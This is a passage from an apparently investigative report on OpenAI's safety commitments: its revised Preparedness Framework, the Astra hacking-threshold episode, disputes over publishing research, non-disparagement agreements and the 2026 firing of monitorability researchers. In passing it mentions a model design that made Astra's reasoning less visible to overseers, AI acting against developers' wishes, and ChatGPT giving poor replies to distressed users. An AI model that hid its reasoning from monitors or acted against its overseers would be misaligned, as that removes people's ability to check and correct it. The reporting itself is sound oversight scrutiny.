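A sensible argument for the change is that people who use a model through ChatGPT can't retrain it, so testers may learn little about what those users could do by testing a specially trained version. OpenAI also kept a related promise to test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. But removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new skills, and a thief who copied the weights could fine-tune them freely. The new policy therefore relies more heavily on OpenAI's security, which Saunders and Aschenbrenner had called inadequate.

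"Quietly" is a fair description of how OpenAI narrowed this promise. The new version ends with a list of 12 key changes, and OpenAI was frank about several of them, including its decision to "deprioritize safety drills". On this subject, it wrote only that it was providing "more detail" about how it brings out a model's abilities. Someone who read the list without comparing the two versions would not have learned that OpenAI had narrowed the promise. The narrowing counts as admitted, however OpenAI describes it, because both texts are the company's own.

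Several other commitments changed at the same time.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including after any more than twofold increase in effective computing power | Before release, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties "will" audit the evaluations | Third parties test models if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
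| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | No longer a priority |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Handled outside the framework |
| AI that acts against its users' or developers' wishes | One brief requirement for the most dangerous models | A detailed set of possible safeguards |

OpenAI also changed how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. Under the 2023 rules, it would repeat the same tests after adding safeguards to a model and release it only if its risk score was "medium" or lower. In 2025 it called this approach "flawed" and said it would assess each safeguard separately. The criticism was reasonable, because a model may refuse every dangerous request in a test and still comply with one from a skilled user. But outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement that the company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

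The AI Lab Watch newsletter made a similar criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked. The newsletter did find the new version better organised and much better on the danger of AI systems misbehaving inside the company.

OpenAI had called the framework a "living document" from the start, and Anthropic has changed its published commitments too. A company that revises a rule before acting differently has not broken it, so a critic has to check which version was in force on the day of the alleged breach. Revising a safety policy as the technology changes makes sense, and a company that could never do so would probably promise very little. But a promise gives the public less assurance if the company can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient.

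OpenAI did run the kind of test Adler wanted when its new policy called for one. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model to test whether an attacker could push it past the framework's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. The review was deliberately narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. Still, an outside group confirmed that these tests took place, which nobody has done for the models that worried Adler.

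In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

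OpenAI can argue that this was consistent with its framework, because the evidence was preliminary and the rule applies to models that have reached the Critical level. It might also say that its new security requirements were the safeguards it had promised to specify, though it did not describe them that way in its announcement. A critic could reply that if OpenAI thought a model might be that dangerous, it should have stopped all work on it until it knew. OpenAI had not said how certain it must be before it halts work on a model.

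Whether OpenAI broke this rule is therefore untested. That question is separate from a complaint that OpenAI violated California law by breaking its framework. The most useful evidence would be the Safety Advisory Group's decision on Astra and the date OpenAI approved safeguards for the Critical level. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to document such decisions, but allows it to redact or summarise what it publishes about them.

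## Did OpenAI publish what its own research on risks and harms showed?

OpenAI decides which of its research findings to publish. In a policy paper on jobs, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "we aim to be first to truth about AI's impacts". Because this is an aim and not a promise to publish everything, one unpublished study would not contradict it. Former employees have mostly complained more broadly that the company made some kinds of work harder to publish and so gave the public a selective picture of the risks.

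### Kokotajlo and Brundage on publishing from inside OpenAI

In August 2024, four months after he left OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). A spokesperson said the company agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was "crucial", but did not address who was reviewing the papers.

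Kokotajlo had worked in governance research for about two years, so he was well placed to hear about colleagues' trouble with reviewers. But he named no paper, reviewer or decision. Counting OpenAI's publications would not test his claim, because the safety staff had also shrunk. He said that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there, and a group that loses nearly half its researchers will probably publish less even if nobody interferes.

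Miles Brundage, the head of the AGI Readiness team, gave a milder account when he resigned that October after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI was so high-profile, and so many people reviewed its work from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to limit some publishing and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own limits, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

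Brundage did not say that anyone had blocked a finding because it was unwelcome. His account could also describe a slow review in which too many departments had a say, which would frustrate a researcher but is different from hiding a risk. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) went further than Brundage had, reporting that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

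Brundage had reasons to be tactful. Altman and others commented on drafts of his post, and OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his future work. He had not decided whether to accept, because he worried about his independence.

He also wrote in his post that the AI inside the companies was not far ahead of what anyone could already use. If he was right, OpenAI was not hiding much about how powerful its models were in late 2024. He added that no frontier AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Two months earlier, OpenAI's spokesperson had told Fortune that the company was proud of its record on safety. Both statements can be true, since a company can handle today's models well and still be unprepared for much stronger ones. But someone who heard only the spokesperson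 would have been more reassured than OpenAI's leaders apparently were.

Brundage therefore corroborates Kokotajlo's claim that publishing had become difficult, but not his claim about lobbyists. The one paper Meyer mentions in this connection was published. It was about AI safety and implicitly criticised OpenAI, and Altman had berated Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing it. Toner worked for a university, so the episode shows how Altman reacted to criticism but little about how OpenAI reviewed its own researchers' papers.

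### How OpenAI retold the release of GPT-2

Brundage's second complaint, in March 2025, was about how OpenAI described its past. When the company announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full version because it feared misuse. It let some news outlets try a demo, then released part of the model and, months later, all of it. Some academics thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, perhaps for publicity.

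In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. That expectation was a reason to treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI said it had approached GPT-2 this way. It now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, learning from how people use it and improving the safeguards.

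Brundage, who had been closely involved in planning the GPT-2 release, replied that the release was already iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he said that "none of it" depended on expecting a sudden jump. He liked most of the post, but feared that this passage set up a burden of proof under which the company would hold nothing back unless staff had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

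The release dates support Brundage. So does OpenAI's stated reason for withholding GPT-2, "concerns about malicious applications", because someone can worry about spam and propaganda without having a view on how AGI will arrive. His claim about motives is harder to check. He can describe his own, but some of his colleagues may have been thinking about sudden jumps, and only their emails and notes from 2019 could show that. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

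OpenAI seems to have edited the passage soon after publishing it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version in which the company called its old level of caution "disproportionate" and said it "didn't release the model". The version now online replaces "disproportionate" with "outsized" and adds "initially" to the statement that OpenAI didn't release the model. If thezvi copied the text accurately, OpenAI corrected a factual error and softened its judgement, but kept the explanation that Brundage rejected.

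Anyone could test this claim without a leak, because the history of GPT-2 was public. The dispute matters more for what it suggests about later decisions. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering "potential future justifications" for departing from its earlier safety standards.

### Tom Cunningham and the economic research team

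When OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team, the economists who had worked under Brundage moved to a new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, WIRED later reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran political operative. So one research team reported to the side of the company that handles politics, which gives some support to Kokotajlo's remark about lobbyists, although he was talking about AGI risk and this team studied jobs and productivity.

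Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he told colleagues of a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which drew on WIRED's reporting. At least one other team member had also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred favorable findings, such as one that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

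The accusation became stronger as other outlets repeated it. eWeek reported that Cunningham described a tension between two roles. Gizmodo wrote that the team was "pretty much functioning" as an advocacy arm, and Futurism's *Closed Book* called it a "propaganda arm". A researcher can feel pressure to produce advocacy and still publish honest work. Cunningham had co-authored OpenAI research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his staff page at METR, the evaluation group where he now works.

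OpenAI denied suppressing research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered "where societal impacts or disruptions may arise". But a larger team can publish more studies and still withhold those with unwelcome findings, so the expansion alone does not show that OpenAI published what it found.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". But OpenAI was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, he wrote, so people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes". He wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish. This approach is defensible, but it could delay bad news more than good news, because a worrying result might wait until someone has a remedy to announce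 with it.

OpenAI has since published some findings it might have preferred to withhold. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, by how AI might affect them. It put 18% of those jobs, or roughly 27 million, at relatively high risk of automation. The company said this was not a forecast of job losses and that unemployment had risen more in some occupations with less exposure to AI. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) emphasized the reassuring side.

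The jobs study counts against the idea that OpenAI refuses to discuss automation. But it appeared seven months after Cunningham resigned and four months after WIRED's story, so it cannot show what the company was willing to publish while he was there. OpenAI's later *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) may do more to reassure sceptics, because it came with data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. Outside researchers can download the data and draw their own conclusions, although OpenAI still chooses what to include.

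Several people told WIRED about the team's discontent, so that part of the story is corroborated. The claim that OpenAI held back unwelcome findings is disputed, and no one in these accounts names a study that OpenAI stopped.

### Adler's request for evidence on mental health

Fortune (2025) reported that in mid-October 2025 Altman announced ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults" from December. OpenAI said it had reduced the harm that ChatGPT did to users' mental health. In a New York Times essay that month, Steven Adler, whose work at OpenAI had included safety programmes for product launches, asked the company to show its evidence for this reduction before it allowed erotic content.

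Adler had left OpenAI in late 2024, so he could not know first-hand what it had done about mental health in 2025. But he wanted OpenAI to support a statement it had made in public, and readers can think that reasonable whether or not they trust him. Kokotajlo and Cunningham, by contrast, were asking readers to believe their accounts of events inside the company.

Some of the harm was already visible from outside OpenAI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, by Wilkins, reports that Adler had read the long ChatGPT conversation of Allan Brooks, a Canadian father who wrongly came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Outsiders can see what the chatbot wrote when a user shares a conversation like this. But they can't tell from one conversation how common such cases are or whether they are becoming rarer. That requires data from a large number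 of users, which OpenAI has.

Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and was not loosening its mental-health protections (Fortune, 2025). The company also said it was building a system to estimate users' ages, which would treat anyone whose age was uncertain as a minor (Fortune, 2025). That might keep erotica away from children, but an adult in a mental-health crisis would still pass the age check.

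OpenAI published its most detailed evidence on 27 October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of trouble in a given week, and how much less often an updated GPT-5 gave replies that fell short of the company's guidelines.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Drop in poor replies in real use, compared with the August 2025 GPT-5 | Drop in poor replies in clinicians' ratings of hard cases, compared with GPT-4o |
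|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% |

These percentages are small, but more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Platformer calculated that about 560,000 of them showed signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million had conversations that suggested suicidal plans. Some people fall into more than one group, so the numbers cannot be added. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people would have been unwell anyway.

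OpenAI reported that the new model's replies were better than those of two older models. It also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning in a single week, but it gave no earlier figure, so readers cannot tell whether that share was rising or falling. OpenAI warned that it might change how it measures these things, which would make later figures hard to compare with these.

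Even the baseline for replies is incomplete, because OpenAI did not say how often the model gave poor replies in ordinary use. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The difference matters a great deal because more than a million people are at risk each week.

The company was more open about its method. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 replies from different models, and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that its system for spotting rare problems would flag some people by mistake. If, hypothetically, the system flagged 7 in every 10,000 users for signs of psychosis and wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 healthy users, about five of the seven would be false alarms. OpenAI did not publish the system's error rates alongside the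 estimates, so outsiders cannot correct for false alarms or for the people the system missed.

OpenAI's automated tests showed a bigger improvement than its clinicians found. In the tests, which used difficult mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the new one, so poor replies fell by about 89%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and found 39% fewer poor replies. These results do not contradict each other, because the comparisons used different older models. But the automated tests scored replies against guidelines that OpenAI also used to train the model, and a model can learn to follow guidelines without improving as much in clinicians' judgment.

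The figures therefore meet part of Adler's request. They are decent evidence that ChatGPT was replying better to people in distress, which ought to help. They do not show that fewer people were harmed, because OpenAI measured what the model wrote, not what happened to users afterwards. They also include no separate results for erotic conversations, which could make some people more attached to the chatbot. OpenAI could provide much of what is missing by applying the same method to conversations from early 2025, publishing results regularly and letting outside researchers check a sample.

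Still, OpenAI has published unflattering findings. It announced that more than a million of its users a week might be planning suicide, which a company determined to hide bad news would be unlikely to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that staff using a new model saw failures that the company's usual tests had missed.

### What would prove that OpenAI withheld research

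Outsiders cannot examine a study they don't know exists. If they do hear of one, they still have to find out why it wasn't published. The results may have been weak, or the paper may have contained users' private data or details that would help someone build a weapon. Brundage wrote that companies need ways to show that they are safe without revealing valuable or dangerous information. They face the same difficulty when they have to justify keeping a paper private.

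The best place to start would be successive drafts of a named paper, which would show whether a finding disappeared or became vaguer. Reviewers' comments would show who had asked for the change and why. A lawyer's note about users' privacy would help OpenAI's case, while a request from the communications staff to drop a figure on job losses because it looked bad would support Cunningham's.

Brundage came closest to naming a paper. He wrote in October 2024 that his team had been developing a framework for describing "levels of AI", and that he hoped to publish a related paper with OpenAI "before long". He did not suggest that anyone was blocking it. But a journalist or a senator could ask OpenAI what became of that paper, while a general complaint about a chilling effect gives them nothing so specific to ask about.

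Drafts would not reveal projects that managers turned down at the start. Many countries address a similar problem in medicine by requiring drug companies to register clinical trials before they begin, so that others notice when results are not published. OpenAI could likewise announce each economic research question before it knew the answer. A register would still miss studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal, and the only evidence of those would be the researchers' own accounts.

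## Were OpenAI's staff free to raise safety concerns?

Outsiders depend on employees for much of what they know about a company's safety work, so it matters whether those employees can speak up without losing their jobs or savings. In October 2026, OpenAI gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company had "always encouraged" staff to raise safety concerns and speak out. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

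Former employees dispute that OpenAI's staff were free to raise safety concerns, on two grounds. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their equity. In the autumn of 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers whose jobs involved working with outside groups.

### Sign, or risk losing your equity

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his resignation thread, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. It banned them from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives" and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. In a passage reproduced on Willison's blog (2024), Piper wrote that she thought a typical leaver's equity was "likely worth millions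 of dollars".

Equity vests when an employee has worked long enough to own it. People at young technology companies often receive much of their pay in equity, and they think of vested equity as money they have already earned. Many employers offer departing staff extra money in return for promising to stay silent, but OpenAI was threatening to take back vested equity.

The company could also apply pressure through its control over equity sales. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could generally sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale. Vox later reported that OpenAI's documents let it exclude former employees from these sales. A former employee could therefore keep their equity but have no way to turn it into cash.

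OpenAI had not publicly promised that former staff could criticise it, so the agreement did not break a promise, but it made the company's other statements harder to check. If a former employee said nothing about safety, a journalist could not tell whether that person had no complaints or had signed the agreement. The lack of public criticism from people who left before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's safety work was in good order at the time.

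### What did Altman know?

Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

In the post quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

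The threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's. OpenAI would have had a reason to cancel equity only if someone refused to sign or broke the agreement.

A few days after Altman said he did not know about the practice, Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his statement. They included incorporation papers, signed by Altman in April 2023, for the entity that managed employees' equity. The papers gave OpenAI broad power over the equity former staff held. Vox also published a termination letter, signed by Jason Kwon, that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In two cases, OpenAI had given people seven days to accept its long and complicated exit papers.

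Altman's signature shows that he approved the company's power over equity, but not that he had read the relevant clauses or knew staff were using them to get people to sign non-disparagement agreements. Chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers have prepared, but these papers governed a large part of what OpenAI paid its employees, and a chief executive could reasonably be expected to know what was in them. What Altman knew is disputed, and the best evidence would be his correspondence with the company's lawyers and human resources staff about exit terms.

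The clause's existence is no longer in dispute, because Altman admitted it. His admission also largely confirms what Saunders told the Senate about the agreements that September, although OpenAI had dropped the requirement by then.

### How OpenAI released its former staff

On 23 May 2024, six days after Piper's first story, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of them from their non-disparagement agreements. It did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

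OpenAI later described the release more broadly, in a letter to five senators on 31 July. Kwon wrote that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. OpenAI had a reason to leave some mutual agreements in place, because they may protect the former employee as well as the company. But if a few remained in force, "all" was too strong, and people outside OpenAI do not know who signed them or what the signers might otherwise have said.

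Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April without signing. The New York Times put the equity he risked at about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. Aschenbrenner also refused to sign. So OpenAI's staff could choose to speak, but only by risking a sum that most people would find very hard to give up. After OpenAI's message in May, Kokotajlo could keep his equity and continue to criticise the company.

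### The Right to Warn letter

The Right to Warn letter, which Kokotajlo helped to organise, appeared on 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of whom worked at OpenAI or had done so. The signatories asked frontier AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
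- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

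OpenAI had largely met the first request two weeks earlier. It had partly met the second in March 2024, when it introduced an "Integrity Line" through which staff could raise concerns anonymously. But the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and outside experts, with anonymity that employees could verify.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. Employees may disagree about whether the other routes have failed, and one who wrongly decides they have could reveal a valuable secret or help an attacker. But a company that can always punish disclosure has less reason to make its internal procedures work. The signatories tried to limit the danger by making publication a last resort, but they did not say who would decide when the other routes had failed.

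All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The company had already promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, which suggests they feared something else, such as dismissal or damage to their careers.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

A group of OpenAI whistleblowers then complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. The SEC has a rule against impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, the group alleged "systemic violations" of federal law and listed four problems with OpenAI's agreements. Senator Warren's office (2024) published a letter to Altman that quotes the list.

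The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to keep the unlawful agreements themselves confidential. They said employees also had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

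Anyone with the agreements can check most of these points by reading them. The SEC or a court would have to decide whether the wording broke the law, and the SEC does not normally confirm that it is investigating a complaint. The publicly known effects were at OpenAI and in Congress. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI wrote to staff again and updated its documents in July 2024. The complaint may have prompted this, given the timing, but senators were also asking questions that month. Senator Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements on 1 August, and Warren and Representative Trahan followed a week later.

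OpenAI told the senators that its employee handbook now banned retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. This was a sensible question, because a departing employee might not rely on a handbook that was more generous than their contract.

They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone who used it had faced discipline. OpenAI could publish those numbers without identifying anyone. The numbers would be better evidence of whether staff felt free to speak than the line's existence is, although a low number of reports could mean either that people had few concerns or that they did not trust the line.

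Even a successful complaint to the SEC would have given the Right to Warn signatories only part of what they wanted. An employee may think a test was rushed or a model is dangerous without believing anyone has broken securities law.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

The non-disparagement terms affected departing staff, but complaints about OpenAI in 2026 have mostly been about the treatment of staff who wanted to stay.

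OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy work, in early January 2026. She had voiced doubts about the planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, including whether OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation content and keep minors away from adult material. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reported that OpenAI praised her work and said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

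Newser's headline suggests a link between her objections and her dismissal, but the only evidence Newser gives is the timing. Other staff and members of an advisory council on well-being had also objected to adult mode, and the story mentions no action against them. This is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, though a vice president's objections may have been more inconvenient than theirs.

Outsiders cannot settle this case without seeing the discrimination complaint, the evidence for it and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against other executives. Employers have good reasons to keep such files private, partly to protect the person who complained. Even if the complaint was well founded, managers could have acted on it more readily because she had objected to a product.

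### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

There is much more public evidence about the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, mostly because the three described them in detail. On 8 October they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees in which they described what each had worked on and answered the accusations they knew about.

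Korbak and Balesni both studied monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had tried to find out why monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni had helped found the evaluator Apollo Research. Both took part in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang, a programme manager, had led a team at the UK government's AI institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

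Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the break-in. He wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company did not specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing.

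A technical contact has to share information that the public does not have, so outsiders can conclude very little from the fact that Korbak did so. They would need to know whether he shared something he should have withheld or used a channel that OpenAI had forbidden. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time" and that he tried to follow them as they stood then. If that is right, he may have done something in August that OpenAI prohibited only later.

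**Balesni** gave a similar reason for his dismissal. He had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and that it implied he had leaked its intellectual property. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he denied sharing any. In the letter, the three wrote that he had coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

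Those directors and executives could confirm or deny much of this account, but their support for the project would not prove that they had approved every document he sent.

Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with no sign of whom they were for, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She reported this to the executive "within minutes" and asked IT again to remove her access.

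Her account is the easiest of the three to check, because email systems normally record who opened a message and when, and her requests to IT should have dates. If the records match her account, dismissal looks like a harsh response to one accidental click, but OpenAI's decision is much easier to understand if they show that she opened many of the executive's messages after she had stopped recruiting.

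### OpenAI's answer

When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter, it posted a longer statement on X. It wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), and added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

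OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This is hard to reconcile with Korbak's statement that the company gave him no reason except METR. OpenAI may have had other reasons that it did not tell him, or it may have been describing the three researchers' combined conduct. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken and how the company protected employees who raised concerns.

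In the memo, the research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. The three had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, support open discussion between its safety staff and outside researchers, and spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups.

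The last request is in tension with OpenAI's claim that its policies were already "clear". The company could reply that its rules on confidential data were clear even if its rules on working with evaluators were not, but Korbak and Balesni were dealing with cases where both sets of rules applied.

The memo's statement that OpenAI had "always encouraged" people to speak out is historically wrong. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers banned departing staff from ever criticising the company. The memo's author may have been thinking only of current employees, but many of them would have known that they would be given the same papers when they left.

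Some evidence supports OpenAI's denial that it dismisses people for speaking out. In July 2026, 394 of its employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a public petition calling for the industry to slow down its most advanced work. Wang had coined the term "pacing", and all three researchers posted on X in September in support of pacing or about safety concerns. If OpenAI had wanted to punish people for such opinions, it could have punished hundreds of others. The three stood out more for their contact with outside groups, or in Wang's case for access to an executive's email, than for their views. But a company can also punish a few prominent people to deter the rest.

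### The Signal messages

Later in October, the Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's investigation. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about a design in OpenAI's Astra model that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month, its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

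OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The investigators found that some of the Signal chats were set to delete messages after a certain time. The three deny leaking to The Information. In their letter, they wrote that the article had "undermined our own work" on getting companies to limit designs that are difficult to monitor.

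That argument is plausible, since rival companies may be less willing to negotiate with people they suspect of leaking. But someone who wanted to stop OpenAI from using such a design might also have thought publicity would help. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and let outsiders examine them. That description suggests a possible motive for the researchers to leak and for OpenAI to remove them.

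The disappearing messages do not prove much either. Many people who care about security use the setting routinely. A company tracing a leak will understandably be interested in deleted messages, especially those sent to someone at another organisation. But Redwood was one of the two groups OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the Hugging Face break-in, so contact with a Redwood researcher was not in itself suspicious. The deletions also hurt the researchers, who may now be unable to show that the chats were harmless.

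OpenAI had other reasons to worry about security that autumn. Free Press Journal reported that police had recently arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging a meeting room at the company. A company in that position might well investigate its staff more aggressively than usual, whatever it thought of their views on safety.

The case resembles Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, when OpenAI also alleged a leak to outside researchers and he said he had followed normal practice. Neither case is evidence of who was right in the other. But together they suggest that OpenAI's safety staff and management have disagreed for at least two years about what employees may tell outside researchers, and that staff learned the limit only when someone lost their job.

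### What neither side has published

Several records could settle specific parts of the dispute. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers appear to have published any of them.

| Record | Who should have it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The findings of OpenAI's investigation and the policies it relied on | OpenAI | Which rule each researcher allegedly broke, and whether it was in force at the time |
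| Korbak's messages to METR | OpenAI, Korbak and METR | Whether he shared more than OpenAI had agreed to let METR see |
| The documents Balesni shared and his managers' replies | OpenAI and Balesni | Whether he removed sensitive details and had approval |
| Wang's requests to IT and the mailbox's access records | OpenAI | When she asked to lose access, what she opened and how soon she reported it |
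| The Signal chats with Greenblatt | The people in the chats, if any messages survive | Whether anyone discussed confidential model designs |

The researchers also mentioned rumours about a "board-level memo" that someone had shared. They wrote that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked.

Both sides have reasons to withhold details. OpenAI cannot describe a leaked design without revealing more of it, and it may be wary of a lawsuit. The researchers are probably still bound by confidentiality. But OpenAI could name the policies it believes they broke without disclosing any secrets, and either side could ask for an independent reviewer to read the rest in private. Balesni publicly invited the company to send the three of them its specific concerns. He predicted that it would not, because he believed the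 stated reason for their dismissal was a pretext.

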